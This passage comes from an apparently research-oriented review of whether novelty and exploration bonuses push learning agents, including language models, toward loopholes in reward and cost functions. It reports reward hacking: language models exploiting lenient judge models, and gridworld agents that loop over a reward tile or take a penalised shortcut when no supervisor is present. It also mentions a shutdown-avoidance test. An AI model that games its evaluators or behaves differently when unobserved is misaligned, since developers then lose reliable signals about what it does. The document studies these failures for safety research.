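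In the 32 settings that came from real regulations, Liu and colleagues had removed the amendments that authorities later made to close known loopholes. On average, the trained model rediscovered 61 per cent of the loopholes behind those amendments. A model that was given its own growing list of patches but no training found 43 per cent. Liu and colleagues report that patches written by language models often closed a shallow version of an exploit and left the underlying mechanism intact. Patching and discovery did not reach a stable point, because each new patch redirected the search towards subtler loopholes.

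This is evidence that plain language alone will not make patches general enough. It is weaker evidence against Armstrong's proposal, because the model was rewarded for complying with the patches and scoring well, but not for inferring their purpose.

### Eurisko's two fleets

Discussions of the problem sometimes cite a much older case, Eurisko, a discovery program that Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford University. In 1981 he used it to design a fleet for the national tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction war game that gave players a trillion imaginary credits and well over a hundred pages of rules. In the usual retelling, Eurisko won with a bizarre exploit, the organisers patched the rules, and the program found a similar exploit.

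Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, gives a more complicated account. Most entrants in 1981 brought about 20 large ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. It also had a tiny, agile ship that no reasonable opponent could hit. If the battle went badly, that ship could hold the line alone while the rest withdrew for repairs before resuming the fight. The organisers changed the rules to remove these designs, for example by prohibiting repairs. The changes made most of Eurisko's best designs illegal or useless but opened other loopholes, such as a ship that sank itself when damaged so that it would not reduce the fleet's agility.

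Eurisko's fleet won again in 1982. In an interview for *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), Lenat recalled that the organisers had announced the final rules only a week or so before the tournament. After the second win, they told him they would discontinue the event if he entered and won again, and he withdrew.

The patches failed, but the replacement strategy was hardly the nearest one. Most of the ships in the 1982 fleet were very fast and had no armour, almost the reverse of the 1981 fleet. Eurisko kept a general heuristic it had derived from its simulated battles, which was to choose a value that is nearly, but not quite, extreme. Both fleets also lacked large guns.

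A smaller trick fits the theory better. Under the 1981 rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough crew. If the organisers had switched to powers of nine, the same trick would have worked with ships that needed 80 people and carried 82, since the first hit would have left 81.

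About every 12 hours of machine time, Lenat deleted heuristics he considered invalid and rewarded the ones he liked. He credited himself with 60 per cent of the win. The case is good evidence that a search through a rich set of rules can still succeed after a patch, but his involvement makes it poor evidence about what an agent does on its own.

### Two reasons to abandon an exploit

When a patch blocks an exploit, an agent that pursues a goal moves to a substitute because it serves the same goal. Until then, the agent has no reason to leave an exploit that still works. An agent that pursues novelty leaves even an unblocked exploit, because the exploit becomes familiar and the novelty bonus fades. It also has no particular reason to choose another exploit next, since an unfamiliar empty room is just as rewarding.

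A robot that maximises r + βn does some of each. Suppose that the designers have not yet discovered the damage, that β is 0.1, and that the robot uses the count bonus 1/√N:

| Route | Reward per trip | Trips so far | Reward plus β × bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the store | 1.00 | 400 | 1.005 |
| Side wall of the store | 0.98 | 4 | 1.030 |
| Main aisle | 0.95 | 10,000 | 0.951 |

The bonus leads the robot to try the side wall even though nobody has forbidden anything; otherwise it would stay in the middle of the store. After 12 trips, the total for the wall has fallen to 1.005, and the robot begins to favour the middle again. When the designers penalise the middle, the robot switches to the wall at once because it has already learned that the wall is almost as quick. A robot rewarded only for deliveries might never have tried the wall and might have gone back to the aisle, at least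 until it came across a substitute by chance.

Discoveries that remain after the novelty bonus is gone can also weaken a patch. The patch removes the best option, but the agent has already found the second best and can switch to it immediately. Exploration may also let the designers see the side-wall route before they write the patch, if somebody is watching and the damage is visible.

How much a patch helps depends on where the blocked visits go. Suppose that a share p of the robot's outings falls inside the patch, with an average cost gap of g, and that the outings which replace them have an average gap of g′. The expected gap then falls by

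p(g − g′)

In the earlier example with β = 2, p was 0.08 and g was 10, so the expected gap was 0.80. If the patch redirects the blocked visits to harmless empty rooms, the expected gap drops to zero. If it redirects them to a neighbouring route that does 9 units of damage, the gap drops only to 0.72. Pure novelty-seeking tends to produce the larger drop wherever most unfamiliar places are harmless, while goal-seeking tends to produce the smaller one because the options that serve the goal equally well are often harmful for the same reason.

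A patch can also make its surroundings more attractive to the robot. As in the corridor, a penalty preserves the novelty of the area it covers. A physical change can add novelty directly. Suppose the designers put a red barrier across the middle of the store. The robot has passed that spot 400 times, but never with a barrier there. Under random network distillation, the bonus there probably rises again, which gives the robot a new reason to approach. The nearest place to view the barrier is the floor alongside it, which is just as fragile. The attraction fades as the robot gets used to the barrier, but cells may crack in the meantime. This effect follows from how the bonus works, but its size would have to be measured by experiment.

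### Withholding the reward for old goals

Electronic Arts, a games company, has automated a cycle of this kind for testing. Its playtesters look for weaknesses in the computer-controlled goalkeeper of an ice hockey game and must start again whenever developers change the goalkeeper or the game. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) trained agents to do some of this work on a development version of NHL 26. Each agent controlled one attacking player against the goalkeeper and earned reward for goals, with smaller amounts for bringing the puck closer and for promising shots.

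In 20 ordinary training runs with different random starting points, the agents settled on only two ways of scoring. Nine used a snapshot from the left side of the goal and 11 used a backhand from the right. To find a third weakness by this method, the developers would first have had to patch the goalkeeper against both.

The new method, RAID, replaces the repair with a change to the reward.

1. Train an agent until it scores on 90 per cent of its attempts or stops improving.
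2. Let it score 100 goals, and record the average position of its shots and the type it used most often.
3. Train a new agent from scratch, with no reward for shots of a recorded type within 2 metres of the recorded position for that type.
4. Repeat.

In each of two experiments, ten agents found the original two strategies and eight more. Six of the strategies were exploits that human testers had already found when Fuchs and colleagues first showed their results to the development team.

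The variety came from withholding reward. RAID has no curiosity bonus, unlike game-testing agents that earn extra reward for visiting unfamiliar parts of a game. Its learning algorithm encourages random variation in the agent's actions, but the 20 ordinary runs used the same algorithm and still found only two patterns. RAID is therefore a fairly clean demonstration that, under repeated patches, the same goal-seeking search finds another good solution when one is blocked.

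Some of the replacements were close to what the mask excluded. In one experiment, the second and eighth agents shot from almost the same position but used different types of shot, which the rule treats as different strategies. The 12th and 13th agents also shot from nearly the same place but skated there from opposite sides, so their strategies are close when compared by shot position but far apart when compared by path. Which strategy is "nearest" therefore depends on the measure of distance, and the designers' measure may not be the one that predicts what the next agent will find.

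The mask also missed some goals at first, because the software recorded strategies only when an agent shot the puck. To the researchers' surprise, some agents learned to score without shooting. Fuchs and colleagues see this as an example of how hard it is to define exploits before seeing them.

Another agent learned to shoot from two positions, depending on where it started. It took about a third of its shots more than 2 metres from its average shooting position, so later agents could still earn reward for copying those shots. The mask would fail almost completely if an agent divided its shots equally between two points 5 metres apart. The recorded average would lie halfway between them, so a circle of radius 2 metres around it would contain neither point, and the next agent could learn exactly the same behaviour.

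Successful new strategies became rarer as more were excluded. Fuchs and colleagues extended one of the experiments to 30 agents, which took 48 hours, and counted a strategy only if it scored at least 10 per cent of the time. All of the first ten agents met this threshold, followed by six of the next nine and three of the last 11. A game with one attacker and one goalkeeper is apparently small enough for repeated exclusion to use up most of the good options. But failure to find a strategy doesn't prove that none remains. Each of the two experiments found something that the other missed, and Fuchs and colleagues warn that a repair hasn't necessarily worked just because the exploit doesn't appear in a second run.

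### Nearest, or most exposed?

If distance is a poor guide to the next exploit, something else may be better. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose a quantity that developers can measure before training. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with another language model as the judge of its answers and the only source of reward. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers as correct. Lyu and colleagues sorted worthless answers into 14 patterns and defined the *exposure* of each as

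exposure = N × p × a

where p is how often the starting model produces the pattern, a is how often the judge accepts it, and N is the number of responses per training step, here 256. Exposure is thus the number of rewarded exploits to expect in each step at the start of training. In one of their tests, the model produced one pattern in 1.4 per cent of its responses and the judge accepted it 90 per cent of the time, for an exposure of 3.2. A second pattern was more common, at 1.9 per cent, but the judge accepted it only 30 per cent of the time, for an exposure of 1.4. Training amplified the first.

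The starting model almost never produced any of the patterns on its own, so Lyu and colleagues added them to its earlier training data at three different rates. They rotated the rates so that each pattern was sometimes common and sometimes rare. Twelve of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges, led to exploitation. The first pattern to take hold had the highest exposure in all 12 of these runs, the highest acceptance rate in six, and was the model's most frequent pattern in only two. No pattern with an initial exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs.

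Lyu and colleagues tested a patch in four further runs. Each repeated an earlier run with one pattern masked, meaning that a rule rejected it whatever the judge decided. They recorded their predictions beforehand. Exposure correctly predicted the next exploit in three of the four runs, while acceptance rate alone predicted it in none. In two runs, they masked the pattern that the judge accepted most readily, which didn't change which pattern won because the model was already exploiting another one. In the other two, they masked the previous winner, which delayed the first exploit by only 10 and 20 steps in runs of 300 steps.

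Contrary to the prediction, the pattern with the highest remaining exposure did not win. The judge accepted it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the model's responses overall. The training method compares each response with others to the same problem, so a pattern becomes more common only if it does better than its competitors, and a difference of four percentage points is hardly an advantage. The pattern that won had ranked third by exposure, but the judge accepted it 61 per cent of the time. Lyu and colleagues also tried a score that subtracts the average acceptance rate q, p(a − q)/√(q(1 − q)). It moved the winner up to second place but still ranked a different pattern first.

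Exposure predicts the first exploit better than later ones. In six runs, a second pattern took hold after the first, and each time the judge accepted the second more readily. Once the first exploit fills most of the responses, a new pattern has to compete with that exploit rather than with ordinary correct answers, so it can gain only if its acceptance rate is higher. An audit at the start of training therefore goes out of date, even if nobody adds a patch.

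The evidence comes from only one small model and 14 known patterns, and the 12 main runs with exploitation began from just three versions of that model. This limited evidence still suggests a better interpretation of the nearest unblocked strategy. After a patch, the next exploit will probably be the remaining one with the highest exposure. It will often be similar to the old one, because an agent frequently produces variations on what it already does and an evaluator that accepts one variation tends to accept others. But when the agent rarely produces similar exploits, or the patch covers them too, the next exploit can be quite different. This interpretation fits the masked runs and is consistent with Eurisko's second fleet, which differed greatly from the first in design but was easy to reach with the heuristics the program had learned.

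"Nearest" remains useful as a rule of thumb because it requires no measurements. To calculate exposure, developers must already have a list of possible exploits, which the designers of an incomplete cost function lack. Exposure also doesn't measure severity, so a team that patches its most exposed flaws first may leave a rare and disastrous one until last.

For the warehouse robot, the cost function accepts every crossing of the store, so a equals 1 in every blind spot and exposure depends only on how often the robot goes there, which a novelty bonus changes. In the experiments of Lyu and colleagues, the model's natural rate of producing worthless answers implied an exposure of at most about 0.03, roughly 70 times too low for exploitation to begin, and without the added examples no exploitation occurred within 300 steps. In the exponential model of outings, if a familiar option has zero novelty,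 a bonus multiplies the odds of choosing a novel option over it by exp(βn), so a 70-fold increase requires a βn of about 4.2. None of these runs included a novelty bonus, so the figure only illustrates how a strong bonus could lead ordinary training to exploit a flaw that it otherwise would not.

Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, where the model had few correct answers and an accepted exploit earned about 2.6 times as much credit relative to the other responses. Designers tend to add novelty bonuses for tasks like these, where honest success is rare. A bonus might therefore make exploits more frequent on the problems where each one affects training most.

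### When designers can list every exploit

Patches do work when the agent has no other exploits left. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) built a world small enough to check completely, with 25 cells, four of them with dirt, and a bin. The agent can move, pick up one piece of dirt at a time, drop it in the bin, or cover dirt with a rug. Its reward depends on a simple sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty, while the true objective is the number of pieces that reach the bin.

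There are two ways to satisfy the sensor without achieving the objective. The agent can cover the dirt, or it can pick a piece up and never deliver it. An agent with only the sensor for guidance learned to cover dirt and delivered nothing. Osei then added a cost of 1 for each covering and 1 for still holding a piece at the end of an episode. For any policy, the totals over an episode satisfy

sensor gain = deliveries + cost

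The proof consists of checking what can happen to each piece:

| What happens to the piece | Sensor gain | Deliveries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent delivers it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent covers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent still holds it at the end | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent leaves it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cost therefore equals the sensor gain minus the number of deliveries, even though the agent never observes the true objective. If designers enforce a hard limit of K on the cost in each episode, the number of deliveries can never fall more than K below the sensor gain.

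Osei trained the agent with a penalty of 2 units of reward for each unit of cost and did not test a hard limit. The agent's final policy covered nothing and delivered two of the four pieces. Half of each training batch consisted of examples of honest cleaning, which the first agent did not have. These examples account for part of the improvement, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the patch.

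Osei describes the final policy as free of both exploits, but its total cost was 1. Since there were no coverings, that cost must come from a piece the agent was still holding at the end. Discounting may explain this. The agent earns 1 as soon as it picks up a piece, but the penalty of 2 comes at the end of the episode. With Osei's discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 2 that is 14 steps away counts for slightly less than 1, so an early pickup can increase the discounted return even if the agent never delivers the piece. A cost can therefore measure the gap exactly and still be too small or come too late to remove the incentive.

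The identity depends on a complete list of outcomes, as Osei acknowledges. Suppose a programmer adds an action that pushes a piece of dirt under the bin, where the sensor can't see it. The sensor gain rises by 1, but deliveries and cost stay at 0.

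## Evidence on whether exploration bonuses find specification gaps

Game testing provides some evidence on whether a novelty bonus leads agents to places that designers overlooked. Osei could list every way to cheat in a world of 25 cells, but developers of large video games can't do this for a whole level, so some train exploring agents to search for what they missed. A game level is like a cost function in one respect: designers build walls and slopes to keep players out of certain places, and these barriers may have holes.

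### Curiosity as a way to find bugs

At Electronic Arts, Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built a test map 500 metres square, with climbable walls, elevators and long sequences of jumps. They planted bugs in it, including a wall segment that characters could pass through and surfaces that froze them in place. They then trained 320 agents at once, with novelty as the only reward. The training software kept a list of visited positions at least 5 metres apart and paid an agent

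n = 0.5 × (1 − N/500)

for reaching a position with N visits so far. A new position paid almost 0.5, a position with 250 visits paid half as much, and one with 500 paid nothing. Each episode lasted a minute of game time, and new episodes tended to start at rarely visited positions.

The agents covered about 90 per cent of the map in 24 hours, while a random policy with the same rule for starting positions reached only the easily accessible parts. They left the map through the planted hole in the wall and found all the planted traps. They also exposed mistakes that nobody had planted. Agents got stuck in a gap between two objects until the physics engine threw them into the sky. The slope of the walls at one corner let them climb to a platform that the designers meant players to reach by elevator. After Gordillo's team changed the slope, the elevator was the only way up.

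Sestini, Gisslén and colleagues (2022), in *CCPT*, gave the agents somewhere to go. On a similar map, an agent earned 10 for every step it spent in a goal area. Its total reward was

R = αn + (1 − α)m + r

where n is the random network distillation bonus, m is a reward for moving like an expert who demonstrated the intended route, and r is the reward for being in the goal area. The weight α sets the balance between exploring and imitating. In the full method, the software draws a new α between 0 and 1 for each episode and tells the agent its value.

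| Weight on curiosity | Different states covered (millions) | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 (imitation only) | 0.84 | 1 |
| α = 0.5 | 1.14 | 7 |
| α = 1 (curiosity only) | 2.39 | 10 |
| New α for each episode | 1.91 | 13 |

With α fixed, agents that gave more weight to curiosity found more bugs. This comes close to a comparison with and without a bonus, but the agents at α = 0 were a weak baseline because they had an incentive to stay on the demonstrated route. An agent rewarded only for reaching the goal would have been a fairer comparison, although Sestini and colleagues expected such an agent to reach the goal too rarely to learn much. The table also gives only one count per method, with no measure of variation between runs.

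The agents that covered the most ground did not find the most bugs. Agents given a new α for each episode found about 6.8 bugs per million states, compared with 4.2 for agents driven by curiosity alone. The tests concentrated on four goal areas, where a bug often provided a shortcut, so exploring near a route to the goal put agents close to those bugs. Similarly, a warehouse robot that earns a novelty bonus while making deliveries may find time-saving gaps in its cost function sooner than a robot that only explores.

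cMarlTest (2025) extended the approach to two cooperating curious agents, according to the survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026). On levels of a 3D game, the pair achieved higher coverage than a single agent by three different measures. Coverage limits which bugs a tester can find, but it does not measure how many the tester finds.

Agents can also find bugs without a novelty bonus. The survey mentions earlier work at Electronic Arts in which agents with a reward chosen by the user increased test coverage and found exploits. RAID, the ice hockey tester, also needed no bonus. Game testing therefore shows that curiosity is effective at finding design errors, but not that it is the only method or always the best one.

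### Finding a gap is not the same as preferring it

A game tester records a bug after a single visit, but the expected cost gap depends on how often the agent returns. Suppose a building has 1,000 rooms, 20 of which are blind spots where each visit does 1 unit of damage. A curious robot that enters every room once finds all 20 blind spots and does 20 units of damage. A second robot that makes 1,000 trips along its usual route, and cuts through one blind spot on 5 per cent of them, finds only that one but does 50 units of damage. The curious robot looks 20 times worse if we count the blind spots found, but it does less than half as much damage.

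The game experiments mostly measured the kind of result a tester wants. Gordillo and colleagues' software saved a path out of the map only if it crossed the boundary well away from earlier crossings, so the saved paths show distinct exits, not how often agents used them. Leaving the map also ended the episode, so agents could collect no more of the bonus and had some reason to avoid the exits. They apparently found the exits because they went nearly everywhere.

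In one of Sestini and colleagues' examples, an agent does return to a gap. A glitch allowed unlimited jumps in mid-air, and the agent used it to get over a wall and into the goal area. Sestini and colleagues remark that the agent had learned to exploit the glitch and was not just triggering it by chance. The goal reward gave it a reason to keep using the glitch, just as deliveries give the warehouse robot a reason to keep using the shortcut through the battery store.

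Some gaps can lead to irreversible damage, such as a fire, the first time an agent reaches them. For harms of this kind, the number of different gaps an agent reaches matters more than the time it spends in each, so the game tests are directly relevant.

An agent can also reach a gap without anyone noticing. In Sestini and colleagues' experiment, agents with only the curiosity reward found ten bugs, but the software flagged just three as suspicious because it had no demonstrations to compare them with. The full method flagged all 13. A game studio can use the flagged paths to repair the level before players see it. A warehouse robot with no such check can cause damage without its designers learning about the gap.

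### Bonuses in language model training

Researchers now add similar bonuses when they train language models to solve mathematics problems. The model writes several solutions, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and reinforcement learning makes the solutions with matching answers more likely. The specification is this answer check, which does not test whether the reasoning supports the answer or whether the model can still do anything besides mathematics.

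*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests a bonus that rewards a response for differing from the model's other responses to the same problem, either in its wording or in its formulas. Applying this bonus to all responses, or only to wrong ones, made responses extremely long and sharply reduced test accuracy. Writing a long response was an easy way to be different. A length penalty stopped the growth but left the incentive to be different in place, and accuracy stayed poor.

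Their method, DIVER, pays the bonus only on correct responses, caps its size and gradually reduces its weight during training. Hu and colleagues also offer a proof that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. It relies on potential-based shaping, a technique that assigns each state a number, called its potential, and pays the agent for changes in it. Over a whole episode the intermediate payments cancel, leaving the difference between the final and initial potentials. This leaves the ranking of policies unchanged only if the final potential is the same in every episode. In DIVER, the final potential is the diversity of the finished response, so the total bonus is

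γᵀ × diversity of the response

where T is its length. A diverse wrong answer therefore earns more than an ordinary wrong answer, and with a large enough weight it could earn more than a correct one. The protection has to come from the other restrictions, as the experiments with wrong answers suggest.

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, let wrong answers collect a bonus but limit its size. Their measure of novelty, B, is high when the model considered its own response improbable. The total reward is

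r + ω min(|r|/κ, αB)

where r is the reward for correctness, ω is a weight that declines during training, α is a scaling factor and κ sets the cap. With κ at 2 and ω at 1, for example, a correct answer worth 1 can earn at most 1.5, and a wrong answer worth −1 can rise to at most −0.5. No amount of novelty makes a wrong answer as good as a correct one.

The benefit of the bonus depended on reducing its weight, ω, during training. Averaged over four mathematics benchmarks, the model scored 48.2 both without the bonus and with a bonus of constant weight. The score rose to 50.6 when Dai and colleagues kept the weight high early in training and then cut it abruptly. A bonus can apparently help a model discover better solutions but later interfere with using them.

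The same paper describes a second bonus, which is the amount by which several parts of the model disagree about the value of a partial response. They disagreed more on problems from outside the training set than on the training problems. This is some evidence for one step of the argument about missing costs, that value estimates rest on less data where novelty is high. It doesn't show that those estimates are too favourable.

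Limiting the bonus to correct answers keeps the model from being rewarded for nonsense that the checker rejects, but not for mistakes that it accepts. Suppose the checker gives 1 to every accepted answer, and the bonus adds up to 0.5 for novelty. An honest solution of a familiar type earns 1, while an unfamiliar trick that the checker wrongly accepts can earn 1.5. The protection therefore depends on the checker's accuracy. Checkers should seldom make such mistakes on mathematics problems with known answers, so these experiments provide little information about what would happen with a less reliable checker.

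### A separate explorer

Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, go further by not applying the bonus to the model they intend to use. They found that a bonus on every response made training unstable, because the model could raise its reward by producing "novel garbage". Even a bonus restricted to correct answers had drawbacks when they added it directly to ordinary training.

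1. Train one or more *explorers*, copies of the model that receive a random network distillation bonus for unfamiliar correct solutions.
2. Discard solutions that have a wrong answer, run too long or repeat themselves in loops.
3. Keep the shortest remaining solution to each problem, up to 500 solutions per round.
4. Train a *student*, another copy of the original model, to imitate these solutions.
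5. Train the student further with the reward for correctness alone.

A model with 1.7 billion parameters had a mean accuracy of 45.6 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks after ordinary training. Directly adding the bonus reduced this to 45.1 per cent. One round of the new method reached 48.9 per cent, and splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning among several explorers and rounds raised it to 51.8 per cent.

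The results outside mathematics are more relevant to specification gaps. Punjwani and Goldblum tested general knowledge, logic and the ability to follow instructions, none of which the reward measured. On these tests, the model trained directly with the bonus scored modestly below the model it started from. The explorers' reasoning also tended to support their final answers less well. The students showed little of this decline, even though the filter did not check for it.

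A novelty bonus can therefore damage something that the specification omits, but this doesn't show that the bonus made the model seek out the omission. A simpler explanation is that adding any training objective can weaken abilities that aren't rewarded. In the warehouse example, a robot might become clumsier at an unrewarded task, which is a different problem from seeking out the battery store.

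A bonus does not always cause such damage. On three tests outside mathematics, Hu and colleagues measured an average of 58.4 with one version of their bonus, against 55.2 for a comparable method without it. Their starting model scored 27.3 on these tests, so it had much more to gain. They also capped the bonus and reduced it over time, whereas the bonus that Punjwani and Goldblum added directly had a fixed weight and no cap. Either difference could explain the contrasting results.

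### Bonuses for robots

A robot that has never succeeded at its task would never receive a bonus restricted to successful attempts, so *Venture* (Yardımcı, 2026) rewards novelty before any success. The robot's policy is a pretrained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Its reward at each decision has the usual form, r + βn, where n is the number of standard deviations by which the prediction error of random network distillation exceeds its recent average, or zero when the error is below that average. A robot might drop an object or leave its workspace because doing so is new, so Yardımcı sets β so that the average novelty bonus over a whole episode equals a tenth of the reward for one success.

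Keeping the bonus there depends on the software's initial estimates of the average error and its spread, which are easy to overlook. Yardımcı replayed 900 stored episodes to see how the bonus would develop. When the initial estimates came from the first batch of data, the projected bonus soon settled at 0.08 to 0.09 of a success per episode. When they were set to the conventional values of 0 for the average and 1 for the spread, it rose to between 2.3 and 2.9 successes.

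The likely reason is that the raw errors are small. If they average 0.015, then with a starting average of 0 and spread of 1, n also averages 0.015, and the software sets a large β to bring the bonus up to its target of a tenth of a success. As the estimates of the average and spread adapt to the data, n rises to around 0.4, which is typical of a standardised quantity whose negative values are set to zero. Because β was fixed at the beginning, the bonus is then about 27 times as large as intended.

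An error of this size changes which behaviour earns the most reward. If the novelty bonus averages 0.1 of a success, it must become eleven times as large to make up for one lost success. If it averages 2.5 successes, a 40 per cent increase is enough. These figures are projections from stored data, and no robot was trained with the larger bonus. They still show how a designer who meant to choose a cautious weight for the bonus could end up with a reckless one.

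When Yardımcı did train with the bonus, it had little apparent effect. In simulation, the robot practised 90 tasks in two runs, one with the bonus and one without. It had failed 65 of these tasks in all ten of its initial attempts. On those 65, it succeeded in 3 of 1,156 attempts with the bonus and 5 of 1,106 without it. On ten other tasks that it could already do, it succeeded in 74 of 100 attempts before training, 75 after training with the bonus and 66 after training without it. The difference between 75 and 66 could easily be chance, and each condition had only one run.

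Yardımcı also cites another 2026 paper, *Prompt Driven Exploration*, in which a novelty bonus reached 55.5 per cent success on a set of simulated tasks, slightly less than the 58.4 per cent from random variation in the robot's actions. Results like these limit what the robot experiments can show about safety, because a bonus too weak to produce new successes may not produce new accidents either. The novelty signal did work as intended, rating an attempt at an unsolved task as more novel than an attempt at a solved one with a probability of 0.82 to 0.84. However, this doesn't show that the signal can detect dangers the designers forgot, since the tasks a robot can't do aren't necessarily the ones with those dangers.

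### Exploits that come from too little exploration

Some of the best evidence against the claim comes from models that explored too little. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test worlds, into text that language models can read. In some of these worlds, the reward the agent observes differs from a hidden score for what the designers wanted. They trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the observed reward, without a novelty bonus.

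In Boat Race, the agent is meant to complete laps of a circuit but earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The models learned to step back and forth over a single tile. The two largest reached an observed reward of about 22, with a hidden score near zero. In Absent Supervisor, a short path crosses a penalised area, but the observed reward includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present. The models took the short path. Çağatan and Zhao blame insufficient exploration. They argue that the models were competent enough to find a nearby reward immediately, and that training reinforced it before they tried anything else.

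A novelty bonus would counter this habit by encouraging the agent to leave the familiar tile and perhaps complete a lap. It could help for the same reason it helps a warehouse robot whose usual route is the dangerous one.

Whether the agent would then stick with the safe policy depends on the observed reward, and here the test worlds differ:

| World | What trained models did | Does the observed reward favour the intended behaviour? |
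|---|---|---|
| Island Navigation | Most walked into the water, which ended the episode | Yes, by a wide margin |
| Boat Race | Stepped back and forth over one tile | Barely, if at all |
| Absent Supervisor | Took the short path | Not when the supervisor is absent |

In Island Navigation, the observed reward matches the designers' aims. Each step reduces the reward by 1, so a model that wandered without finding the goal scored lower than one that drowned quickly. In one run, the largest model found the goal and scored close to the maximum. More exploration should help here, because the reward favors the better policy once the agent finds it.

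There is less reason to expect a novelty bonus to produce a lasting switch from the exploit to laps in Boat Race. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model, completed laps without any training on the task and received an average observed reward of 24, while the smaller models received about 22 by going back and forth. If these figures are comparable, laps yield only slightly more reward than the exploit. A novelty bonus might lead a model to try laps, but the ordinary reward would do little to keep it doing them once the bonus had faded.

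In Absent Supervisor, the short path earns more observed reward than the safe path when the agent is unsupervised, and thorough exploration would give the agent even better evidence of this. The observed reward therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer the safe path, even if it knows about that path, which makes this a demanding test of exploration. Çağatan and Zhao tried a prompt that told the model to consider unexplored areas and question the obvious move. The model explored more at first but settled on the short path once it had found it.

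Çağatan and Zhao also tried an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for less predictable word choices. A small bonus left the exploits in place, and one ten times larger made the output incoherent. This is little evidence about novelty bonuses, because a model can vary its wording at every step and still move back and forth over the same tile. As they point out, the agent needs to commit to a different route for many steps. A bonus for unvisited tiles would reward that, but they did not test one.

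### What a direct test would need

None of these experiments compares hidden-cost violations with and without a novelty bonus. The game testers varied the bonus but counted bugs instead of harm. In the language model and robot studies, researchers used bonuses but did not deliberately leave anything out of a cost function. Çağatan and Zhao used a hidden score but no novelty bonus. In Mantiuk and colleagues' lava grid, the agents that died had a bonus but no cost function.

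An experimenter could run the missing comparison in the gridworlds with little compute. They would write a cost function that omits one hazard, then train otherwise identical agents with several values of β. They would mainly measure how often each agent visits the omitted hazard, both during training and after the bonus has been reduced to zero. Visits during training would show whether novelty attracts the agent, and later visits whether it has learned to rely on the gap.

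Experiments should also vary the hazard's position. If the argument about missing costs is right, raising β should increase harm when the hazard is in an unfamiliar area and reduce it when the hazard is on the agent's usual route. An experiment with only one of these layouts could make a novelty bonus look dangerous or safe because of where the experimenter put the hazard.

The experimenter would have to watch what the agents do as well as read their scores. In another of Çağatan and Zhao's worlds, an agent gets a good hidden score only if it doesn't avoid being shut down. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41, close to the maximum, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the shutdown tile for an object to collect.

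## Treating novelty as a reason for caution

An agent that computes a novelty bonus already has a rough measure of how unfamiliar its situation is. Designers can reverse the bonus's sign, so that the agent maximises r − βn instead of r + βn and prefers familiar places. In the exponential model of the warehouse, changing the coefficient of n from 2 to −2 reduces the battery store's share of outings from 8 per cent to about 0.4 per cent, and the expected cost gap from 0.80 to 0.04. With no bonus, the gap is 0.20.

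The covariance condition also applies to a novelty penalty, which reduces uncounted harm only if novel outings tend to have larger gaps. If the harm lies on the usual route, in the strip within reach of the loading machine, the penalty raises the expected gap from 0.45 to 0.49 because the robot then hardly goes anywhere else. Someone therefore has a reason to try a penalty if they think a novelty bonus would be dangerous for a particular robot, but little reason to expect a benefit if they find no such danger.

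### Subtracting the bonus

The idea of avoiding novelty instead of seeking it comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and can't try anything out. *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration* (Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues, 2021) explains why such an agent should avoid the unfamiliar. An ordinary agent that overrates an action will take it, see the result and correct its estimate, but an offline agent has no way to do this. Since it prefers the actions with the highest estimates, it tends to pick those whose value it has overestimated most.

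Simply subtracting the bonus from each recorded reward achieves almost nothing, because novelty is close to zero for everything in the recordings. The errors come in when the algorithm estimates what the next state s′ is worth by looking for the best action there, whether or not anyone recorded that action. Rezaeifar and colleagues therefore subtract the novelty at that point:

r + γ max [Q(s′,a′) − n(s′,a′)]

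Q(s′,a′) is the estimated long-run return from taking action a′ in s′, and the maximum is over all possible a′. An unrecorded action's estimated return now has to exceed that of the alternatives by more than the action's novelty. This is a form of *pessimism*, which means lowering the estimated value of an option in proportion to the uncertainty about it.

The method was competitive with the best alternatives on simulated walking and hand-manipulation tasks when n was the error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. It performed poorly when n came from random network distillation. Rezaeifar and colleagues suspect that the prediction error did not separate recorded from unrecorded actions clearly enough. *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2023) later used the same signal more successfully, and *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with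 Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) uses one signal as a bonus for online agents and as a penalty for offline ones.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Offline agents have too little data about the results of their actions. An evaluator that gives wrong scores is more relevant to incomplete cost functions. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested a novelty penalty against such errors. They used a common method for improving a language model's answers, in which the model generates N answers to a question, a reward model (a network trained to predict quality) scores them, and the highest-scoring one is returned. As N grows, the highest-scoring answer is more often one that the reward model overrates.

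Their method works as follows.

1. Generate ordinary answers to the training questions of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Nobody needs to label them.
2. Freeze the reward model, and record the activations of one of its internal layers for each question and answer.
3. Train a smaller network, the predictor, to reproduce those activations.
4. For each new candidate answer, measure the predictor's squared error, u.
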